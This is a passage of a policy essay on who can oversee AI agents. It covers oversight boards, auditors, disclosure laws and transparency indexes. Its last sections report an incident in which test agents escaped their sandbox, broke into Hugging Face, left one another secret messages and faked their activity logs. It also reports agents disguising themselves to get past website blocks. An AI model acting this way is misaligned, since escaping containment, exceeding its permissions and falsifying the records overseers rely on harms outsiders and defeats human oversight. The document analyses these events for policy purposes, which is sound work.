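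The comparison is a little unfair, because the Oversight Board deliberately picks a few cases that can set precedents. The Centre's decisions also do not bind the platforms, and Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms fail to send it the content in dispute. The law lets ordinary people bring disputes to the Centre but gives it no reliable way to make the companies cooperate.

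The Oversight Board would like a role in overseeing AI. In July 2026 it published a study of leading AI models. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described the study as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. In October the Board wrote an open letter on independent oversight to the companies building AI. But GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, relaying an Engadget report from April, says that Meta had so far declined to let the Board work for other companies.

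### Auditors whom the company pays

Professional auditors have some advantages over a board. They can read confidential material under contract, they do the same job at many companies, and their number can grow with demand. A company may also show a hired auditor things that it would fight for years to keep from a regulator.

Reviewers hired by a company can also criticise it. After the May 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the Oversight Board recommended an outside review of bias in Facebook's moderation. Meta commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility, an advisory organisation with no power over Meta beyond what their agreement gave it. The reviewers concluded that the moderation appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, and they traced much of the problem to a shortage of staff who knew the relevant languages. The same shortage had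 let antisemitic posts through. Meta said it would hire more moderators who knew the relevant dialects, and it introduced software to detect violations in Hebrew.

This counts against the view that a paid auditor always finds what the client wants. However, the review happened because another body had publicly asked for it. Without such a request, the client chooses what the auditor examines. *Algorithms under scrutiny*, an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, cites a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, which found that companies typically commission and control any external audits. It also cites an argument by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, that such audits aim to limit liability more than to make anyone accountable. Licensing auditors and setting their standards by law could fix part of this problem, but the client might still pay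 them.

### Groups that can watch and publish

HIIG favours AI observatories, independent institutions that monitor how organisations use AI and publish what they find. It compares them to public health bodies that track outbreaks. It argues that regulators have legal powers but are often short of money, politically constrained and slow to act until something has gone wrong, so an observatory could monitor AI use on their behalf.

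The best-known example is the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries funded by its member governments. It tracks AI policies in 69 countries and is a standard place to compare them. But it has no power to demand anything from companies, and readers can learn little from a list of national strategies about what a particular agent did. Brazil's observatory, launched in 2024, has the broader aim of involving many kinds of people in judging AI's effects. HIIG admits that observatories in general have precarious funding, may soften their criticism to please funders, and have no democratic mandate.

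HIIG's own example suggests that such groups need access to a court that can stop a system. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud, and it disproportionately affected poor and migrant neighbourhoods. HIIG argues that an observatory could have documented this sooner, which is plausible but untested. A court ruling stopped SyRI in 2020. Civil-society groups and FNV, the largest Dutch trade union federation, had brought the case because they had no power to stop the system themselves.

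### Asking the people affected

Companies could also consult the people their systems affect, ideally before building anything. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied how often companies do this. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 governments, international bodies and other non-commercial organisations. The documents mostly recommended participation as a way to give affected communities more say. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

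Most questions in Kallina and colleagues' survey concerned one system that the respondent had worked on. While 28% said that their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public in its development, so at least six in seven of the systems that affected the public were developed without it. Similarly, 32% said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Teams were not significantly more likely to involve a group that they expected to affect, but this finding is weak for the general public because only about five of 130 respondents had involved it.

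The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 came through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who favour it, so the true figures could be lower still. The survey covered AI systems in general, not only agents. The interviews suggest why the figures are low. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had warned of serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared about bad press that would "affect our numbers".

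#### Works councils

Some workers have a right to take part in oversight. In German companies, employees can elect a works council, and the employer pays its costs. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff, and the council can bring in an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system.

This is more power than any other affected group has, but it is narrow. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer could not see what they did there, so the court found no monitoring for the council to veto. A council at the events firm could protect Ana from an agent that tracked her work, but it would have no particular duty to Ben.

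#### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

A citizens' assembly gathers randomly chosen residents, gives them time with experts, and asks them for recommendations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran a similar but cheaper exercise online with 1,000 Americans. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them, but they did not meet or hear from experts.

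Anthropic turned the most popular statements into a set of rules and trained a research model on them, but did not sell that model. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one new principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people. The exercise therefore affected a widely used product, which is more than many consultations achieve. But Anthropic alone decided what to adopt, and the participants had no way to object when it left out the rest. Most of them probably never learned that it had.

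### A layer outside both states and companies

Each of these bodies lacks something, so one response is to combine them. A founding Oversight Board member, writing in Just Security, proposes a "third way" of independent boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils. The boards would make decisions that bind companies, choose their own members from open nominations worldwide, and have to look for emerging risks as well as hear complaints. Money would come from an industry-wide fund, so that no single company could cut off its critics' funding. Each board would also publish what became of its recommendations and report to investors.

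Layered oversight helps because a company that wins over one body still has to face the others. An academic laboratory could test a claim that a board had accepted too easily. But each body may assume that another is watching, and Ben would have to find out which one takes complaints about calendars. A council of users would not include him.

The proposal is weakest on who appoints these bodies and whom they answer to. If a board selects its own members, the company loses control over them, but the public still has none. The essay describes the whole layer as "answerable only to the public interest", which gives the public no way to remove anyone. Lazar's standard is that the people must have authorised those who govern them, and by that standard a board that picks its own successors has much the same problem as the company it oversees. The author concedes that the Oversight Board has too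 many lawyers and too few members from outside North America and Europe.

The layer also seems unlikely to be fully independent of states. A company can agree to be bound, as Meta did, but it can later stop paying. Only a law can force an unwilling company to obey a board or contribute to a fund. The essay models the fund on charges that helped pay for wider internet access, which depended on governments to collect them. A more defensible version would resemble a court, with a legislature setting its powers and budget in public and then staying out of individual cases. That would give the public some control, but it would mean admitting that the third way depends on the state.

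### Leaving most of it to the companies

Companies know more about their agents than anyone else and can act faster. A developer can cut off a dangerous customer in an afternoon, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for both legislation and self-governance, describing self-governance as less forceful but more nimble. For an agent that sorts its owner's photographs, the company's own checks are probably enough.

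Anthropic has gone further than most in restraining itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, has appointed a majority of its directors. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) calls the trust innovative but its workings almost totally opaque. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders keep powers to override it. Yoshino and Lemos would prefer a body with irrevocable funding, members who cannot be removed without cause, and published reasons for its decisions. This closely resembles the Oversight Board, on which they both sit, so they are hardly neutral. But their objection to the trust doesn't depend on that, because outsiders cannot rely on a restraint whose terms they cannot read.

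The case for self-governance is good where the company and the public want the same thing, such as an agent that does not leak customers' passwords. It is much weaker for faults that cost the company nothing, like the one that affected Ben.

| Candidate and example | Information | Competence | Independence | Power to obtain a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert regulator (FINRA) | Can demand records within its remit | High | Industry pays; a government agency supervises | Fines and bans |
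| Security institute (UK) | What companies agree to show | High | Public money; part of government | Mostly publicity |
| Legislature (Australian Senate) | Can demand papers; ministers may refuse | Relies on witnesses | Free of companies, less so of parties | Can change the law |
| Independent board (Oversight Board) | Meta can refuse some requests | High on speech, untested on agents | Rulings protected, future budget not | Binding on single posts |
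| Paid auditor (Business for Social Responsibility) | What the client opens | High | Client pays | None of its own |
| Observatory (OECD.AI) | Mostly public material | High on policy | Depends on funders | Publicity |
| Works council (Germany) | Good on workplace systems | Can hire experts | Staff elect it; employer pays | Can block staff monitoring |
| Public consultation (Anthropic, 2023) | What the company provides | Knows what people want | Company sets the question | None |

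## What developers must publish and what they do publish

Most of these bodies start with what companies publish, and outsiders without legal powers may never get more. Until recently, developers decided for themselves what to publish. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that require some disclosure, but none of these laws would require anyone to explain to Ben why his hall booking disappeared. New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027.

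### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). It is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

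The law covers frontier developers, which its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may put all this in a system card, a document describing a system's abilities, tests and safeguards.

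Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

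The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. An agent that deleted village hall calendars across California would probably not meet this threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face.

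Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore usually learn that something is missing, which a company doesn't have to disclose when it reports voluntarily.

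Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. This secrecy matters for agents because a company may use its most capable agents for its own research long before it sells them.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest companies. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that published nothing could not be fined under it.

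#### Holding a company to its own promises

SB 53 does have one fairly strong feature. Companies used to be able to quietly drop safety promises on their websites, but a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. It can also face one for making a materially misleading statement about following that framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

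*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, defends this approach. Companies know most about the technology, so the law trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The evidence should help legislators decide what to require later, without committing them too early to rules that may not work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces detailed rules.

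Companies write their own frameworks, and a law that punishes breaches gives them a reason to be vague, because a framework full of phrases like "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike one with exact thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The law also lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so outsiders can object to the change but cannot stop it.

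### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally rather different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to rewrite it to follow California's model. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

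The RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk says that large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and that all frontier developers will have to publish transparency reports.

The main difference is who oversees the law. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, that can enforce the act and write further rules. An office with its own staff may notice a thin report that a busy attorney general would miss. In exchange, the state gave up a provision in the original act that let the Attorney General read the unredacted safety plan behind the public version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations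 (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act sends developers' reports to the new office instead.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish frameworks until a year later. The state's emergency management agency will administer the law, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. People harmed by an agent cannot sue under it. Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits.

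Because both states copied California's template, their rules on redaction are probably similar. Other states may follow, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions comparable bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and interest in a federal version. A developer is unlikely to write a different framework for each state, so developers may follow the strictest law everywhere.

### The European Union

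The EU's AI Act imposes one relevant duty on companies that develop general-purpose models and another on companies that develop systems people talk to.

Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation, and companies that build on the model receive a version to help them understand its abilities and limits. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training, from which the developer may leave out trade secrets. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The EU requires more documentation than California, and for more models, but the public sees less of the information that matters for safety.

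The other duty, in Article 50, applies to companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people. They must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If the events firm's agent had emailed the caretaker, it would have had to identify itself as an AI. But it removed Ben's entry through a web page without interacting with anyone, so the duty probably would not have applied.

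#### Which dates now apply

Much published guidance still gives the wrong dates because the EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus. The Official Journal text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, but does not change when the two duties above start. The law firm Cobalt's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms that the Article 50 duties have applied since August.

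| EU duty | Applies from | Changed in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and training summary for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
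| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Yes, from 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus also settled who enforces the rules on many agents. The AI Office is now solely responsible when the same company develops both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. There are a few exceptions, such as law enforcement systems. When a developer builds a system on someone else's model, a national authority is usually responsible.

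On paper, the AI Office has much stronger powers than any of the American enforcers. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to explain its systems. It can fine companies, and it can charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. It must publish its decisions on breaches, and it can act on a complaint from a member of the public. Ben could send one, but he would first have to find out that an agent was involved and which company had built it.

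### Builders that owe the public nothing

All three American laws apply only to developers that have trained a very large model, and many agent builders have not. HubSpot's Breeze, the kit for business agents, supports only OpenAI's models. OpenAI must publish a framework and a report on the model, but HubSpot need not publish anything about the agents its customers make with Breeze. The case is less clear for a builder that fine-tunes another company's frontier model (trains it further for a particular job), because California counts the original training and later fine-tuning together.

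In Europe, HubSpot has to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. A booking agent is not on the high-risk list. If HubSpot's agents did high-risk work, it would have more obligations, but not before December 2027. Even then, most of the technical documentation would go to regulators rather than the public.

A builder whose agent does ordinary office work using someone else's model therefore has no duty under any of these laws to publish how it tested the agent, what the agent may delete, or what has gone wrong. If the builder also sells only outside the EU, these laws don't require it to disclose anything to the public. Deployers such as the events firm are in much the same position, as was MJ Rathbun's operator, who trained no model.

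Legislators wrote the laws this way to avoid burdening small firms, and requiring a safety report from every user of a scheduling tool would produce many useless reports. But the three states measure danger by the size of the model and the developer's revenue. Those are reasonable guides to whether a model could help make a weapon, but they don't predict well whether an agent will harm a stranger, because that depends more on what the builder and deployer allow it to access.

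### Thirty agents and 45 questions

The 2025 AI Agent Index shows what agent developers disclose when disclosure is mostly voluntary. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 general-purpose, publicly available and prominent agents from 95 candidates. They filled in 45 fields of information for each agent, 1,350 in all. They relied on public material such as websites, manuals, demonstrations and research papers, and did not test the agents.

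Seven of the researchers each covered particular topics across all 30 agents, so that one person judged, for example, every agent's approval settings by the same standard. A second person checked each entry. The team then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Developers describe their products fairly well but their safety work badly. The team found no information for 227 of all the fields (about 17%), including 135 of the 240 fields on safety (56%).

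| Type of agent | Number | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms, such as HubSpot Breeze | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents, such as Perplexity Comet | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The two worst categories also tend to run with the least human involvement. Comet is the clearest example. Staufer and colleagues put it at the top of the autonomy scale, yet found no safety evaluation of the agent, no outside testing and no scores on standard tests of ability. Security researchers had already shown that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, so its developer had a known security flaw to report.

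The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests. The team found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Nine developers published scores for how well their agents did tasks, often without any matching safety results. The AI Agent Index website reports that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a safety evaluation of the agent itself. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which were also the only agents in the survey with their own system cards.

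Large AI companies published information in the most safety fields. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight, while Manus and Moonshot AI's product each had information in one. Claude Code's example suggests that a developer can disclose something in every field without revealing trade secrets.

Business platforms often publish a different kind of assurance, certificates for data security and privacy. These indicate that a customer's files are probably safe, but they don't cover whether the agent will damage other people's files. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but doesn't disclose the firm's methods or findings. The team found a reference to a general safety framework for half of the 30 agents and could find none for ten.

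#### What the agents' designs allow

The Index also reports that 20 of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, which makes it easy to give an agent access to another system. The developers of 23 products publish none of the product's code, so outsiders can learn how those agents work only by reading what the developers write about them or by testing them.

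Some programming agents ask before they edit files or run commands, and some browser agents ask before they log in or pay. Ten of the products show the user a detailed record of each action, and six more show a summary of the reasoning. But only nine products have documented technical containment, which keeps an agent away from the rest of a computer or network. For another nine, the team found no documented guardrails. Several business platforms leave it to the customer to switch guardrails on.

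Such a design can be sensible, because a hospital and a hotel need different limits. It also means that people cannot tell from the product's public description how a particular agent will behave, since the events firm, for example, may have turned on every protection or none.

#### How much weight the figures can bear

An empty field in the Index does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. Chinese developers published especially little. Only one of five documented a safety framework, but the team warns that they may comply with standards without saying so publicly. A company may also test carefully but publish nothing on its lawyers' advice.

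The companies had four weeks to point out what the survey had missed, and hardly any did. I take that as weak evidence that there was not much to add, though they may simply have been too busy to answer an email from academics.

The error can also run in the other direction. The team recorded developers' claims without checking them. Filled fields averaged only 14 words, and a developer can fill one by mentioning that it tested something.

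The findings also depend on which agents the researchers chose. They favoured prominent products from large companies and covered only documents in English and Mandarin. They left out specialised agents and any that companies keep for internal use, which they think are much more opaque. They also counted only information about the agent itself, so a builder got no credit for relying on a model with a thorough system card. The researchers made at least one mistake, counting two agents with their own system cards in a passage on ChatGPT Agent but four in the rest of the paper.

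The survey's biggest limitation now is probably its age. It describes products as of 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, so it gives a good picture of what companies disclosed voluntarily but can't show whether the law has changed anything. There is little reason to expect that the law has changed what builders outside its scope disclose.

### Model developers have become less open

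The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has scored the companies that train the models on 100 yes-or-no questions since 2023. The questions cover how a company made its model, what it discloses about the model itself, and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies.

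The average score on the Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to about 40 in 2025. That year IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the measurement. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney), all of which scored low. In 2024 every company had submitted a report, often disclosing information for the first time. In 2025 six companies did not submit one, so the researchers collected the information themselves. Mistral was one of the six, which may partly explain its 37-point drop.

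Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted a report, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, whose overall score was among the best, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. So companies probably did become less open, though by less than 18 points.

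The most useful finding for overseers is that companies usually publish safety test results, but often too little about the method for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If a model was trained on the test questions, a good score may only show that it memorized the answers. SB 53 does not fix this lack of detail, because it requires only summaries of assessments and their results, not enough information to reproduce them.

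### Why a model's system card says little about an agent

Suppose OpenAI publishes an excellent system card for the model that the booking agent uses. The card might report how often the model helps with a cyberattack or makes up facts. The agent's builder then adds instructions to get bookings done, a tool that edits web calendars, a memory of past tasks and a rule about when to ask Ana. The events firm supplies a login that can remove anyone's entry. Ben's booking disappeared because of how these parts worked together, and the model's developer tested almost none of them.

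Staufer and colleagues say that dangerous behaviour can come from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. They warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

Testing the model is still worthwhile. If it readily follows commands hidden in web pages, every agent built on it inherits that weakness, and a builder may not be able to correct it completely. Most agents also depend on a few model families, so evaluators can learn something about many products by testing a handful of models. A bad result is therefore a good reason to worry about agents built on the model, though a good result is much weaker evidence that they are safe.

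A system card for the agent itself is better, but it covers only what the developer chooses to test. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT Agent on following usage rules, resisting attempts to get round its safeguards, false statements, fairness, hacking, autonomy and help with weapons. Most of these tests concern misuse, catastrophe or the quality of service to the user. None of them obviously covers whether the agent leaves other people's property alone.

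SB 53 does little to encourage such cards, because it requires developers to report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A company that gave an existing model a payment tool and permission to act overnight would considerably change the risk to outsiders, but it might not have modified the model.

A more useful card for a booking agent would list its tools, its default permissions and the actions that need approval. It would also include results from tests where the easiest way to finish the job was to damage a stranger's work. The builder could supply all of this, but not which login the events firm gave the agent or whether anyone there had switched off the approval step. No existing disclosure duty would make the firm publish either detail.

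## How outsiders learn that an agent has caused harm

Before anyone outside a company can act on a harm, somebody has to recognise that an agent acted, trace it to a responsible party, report the event, and publish enough information for others to use. Ben can't tell whether an agent acted, because his missing calendar entry looks the same whether an agent or a careless neighbour removed it. Scott Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent, MJ Rathbun, but couldn't trace it to its operator, who eventually came forward anonymously.

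### How a website can recognise an agent

When a browser requests a web page, it sends a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. An agent can use the same line to name itself. A developer can also publish the range of IP addresses its agents use, so that a website can check whether a request came from an address in that range.

Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents in their Index publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges. Another six use strings like those of Google's Chrome browser and send their requests from home or local addresses, so their traffic looks like a person's. For 21 of the 30, the team found no documentation that the agent tells users or outsiders by default that it is an AI. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the customer.

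Agents have a reason to hide what they are, because many websites block automated visitors. An agent that identifies itself may fail at a task that a disguised one finishes. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past such blocks and browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works like a human assistant, and so need not obey the file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should avoid. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

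Perplexity's comparison is reasonable when an agent only reads, since people may open a public page without saying who they are, but it is weaker when the agent changes something. If a human assistant had removed Ben's entry, the caretaker could at least have asked who they were.

### Signed requests

Anyone can type a false name into a user-agent string, but a digital signature is much harder to fake. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a signature that passes. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests this way.

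A signature would help the hall only if the hall's calendar software checked the signature and stored the result with the change. Even then, the hall would learn which product had removed the entry, but not who had sent the agent or whether that person had wanted the entry removed. Signatures also don't help identify agents that don't sign. A website could refuse unsigned changes from automated visitors only if it could recognise those visitors as automated.

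### Who can read the logs

Somebody has to read a log to find out whose agent it was and why it acted. Several parties may hold logs, each covering a different part of the event.

| Record | Who can read it | What it can show about Ben's booking | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string and internet address | The hall's website | Which product probably removed the entry | Small, unless the agent runs on Ana's computer and reveals her address |
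| Signed request | The hall's website | Which product removed it, with little doubt | Small, unless each user has a separate key |
| Website's change log | The hall | Which account removed it, and when | Names of people who hire the hall |
| Agent's activity log | Ana, the events firm and perhaps the builder | What Ana asked for and what the agent did | Ana's messages and files, and those of people she writes to |
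| Model developer's records | The model developer | The text that went into and out of the model | Similar material from thousands of customers |

Ben cannot read any of these. He could ask the hall which account removed his entry and then ask the events firm what happened, and that might be enough. But the hall may keep no record of changes, and the firm may not reply or may have no detailed records. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents offer no way to monitor usage, or only warn users who have reached a limit. The public documents for many business platforms do not make clear whether a customer can inspect an individual run.

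More logging would make tracing easier, but it would expose private information about people who have done nothing wrong. A log detailed enough to explain the deletion may contain Ana's emails to clients, and the longer the firm keeps its logs, the more a thief could steal. Putting Ana's name on every request would be worse, because websites could compare their records and track her across the internet.

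Giving each run a number would be a reasonable compromise. The website would store the number, and only the agent's builder could match it to a customer, much as a number plate identifies a car without displaying the driver's name. In minor cases, the builder could pass Ben's complaint to the events firm without telling him who its customer was. A court could order the builder to reveal the name in serious cases. But the builder would have to keep a list matching numbers to customers, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand for other purposes. The scheme also wouldn't work on someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who put the agent together and would have been the only person holding the list.

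### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The incident is the best-documented case so far of how outsiders learn that an agent has caused harm.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
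| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads it to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI's dates come from its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face had by then found and shut down the intrusion on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

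Hugging Face could recognise the agent because the company employs skilled engineers and the attack was conspicuous, with more than 17,000 automated actions. A smaller harm, such as a single deleted booking, leaves no such pattern. Even in this case, the public learned whose agents they were only when OpenAI worked it out and said so. If the agents had belonged to a company that had poorer monitoring or preferred to keep quiet, Hugging Face might still not know whose they were.

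OpenAI acknowledged its part a day after making the connection, but it had taken much longer to understand the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and about seven weeks passed between the first signs in late May and Hugging Face's announcement. Outsiders could not have asked about those signs because they did not know of them.

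OpenAI also took five weeks after the acknowledgement to publish the details. Three days after the acknowledgement, as outsiders pressed for more information, it promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). It published the report on the same day that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation whose scope OpenAI had limited.

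Anthropic and Meta then disclosed their own incidents, so one company's openness may encourage others. But these disclosures did not cover every incident. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. In July, KQED had asked how often models had gone astray at companies that chose not to disclose it, and said that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. The German case suggests that this had happened at least once.

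### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 was already in force in July, and it requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's and Illinois's laws, which are not yet in force, define the term identically. The definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
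2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories apply only after harm has occurred. The second covers only harm from a risk on the scale described earlier (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The government would hardly need a company's report to learn of harm that large. Under the first category, if a gang stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state until somebody was hurt.

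Nobody was physically hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the known losses were small, so whether OpenAI had to report it depends on the fourth category. Within days of the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through that category's requirements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

#### Deception

The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks deceptive, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena point out that public reports in July did not reveal whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

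Later evidence makes this requirement easier to satisfy. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on seems to count as deceiving the developer. The finding also means that a log is good evidence only if the agent it describes cannot edit it.

#### Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour

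OpenAI was evaluating the models at the time, and KQED says the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena argue that the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. They say this one was meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment and, as far as they know, OpenAI did not design it to see whether models would attack a real company.

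Their reading fits the wording better. It also better fits the purpose of the exclusion, which is to spare developers from reporting a model that lies in a test of whether it will lie. That purpose doesn't extend to a test that affects an outsider.

#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest requirement to meet. The ability to hack on its own makes a model more dangerous, but almost any gain in ability does so in some way. The attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

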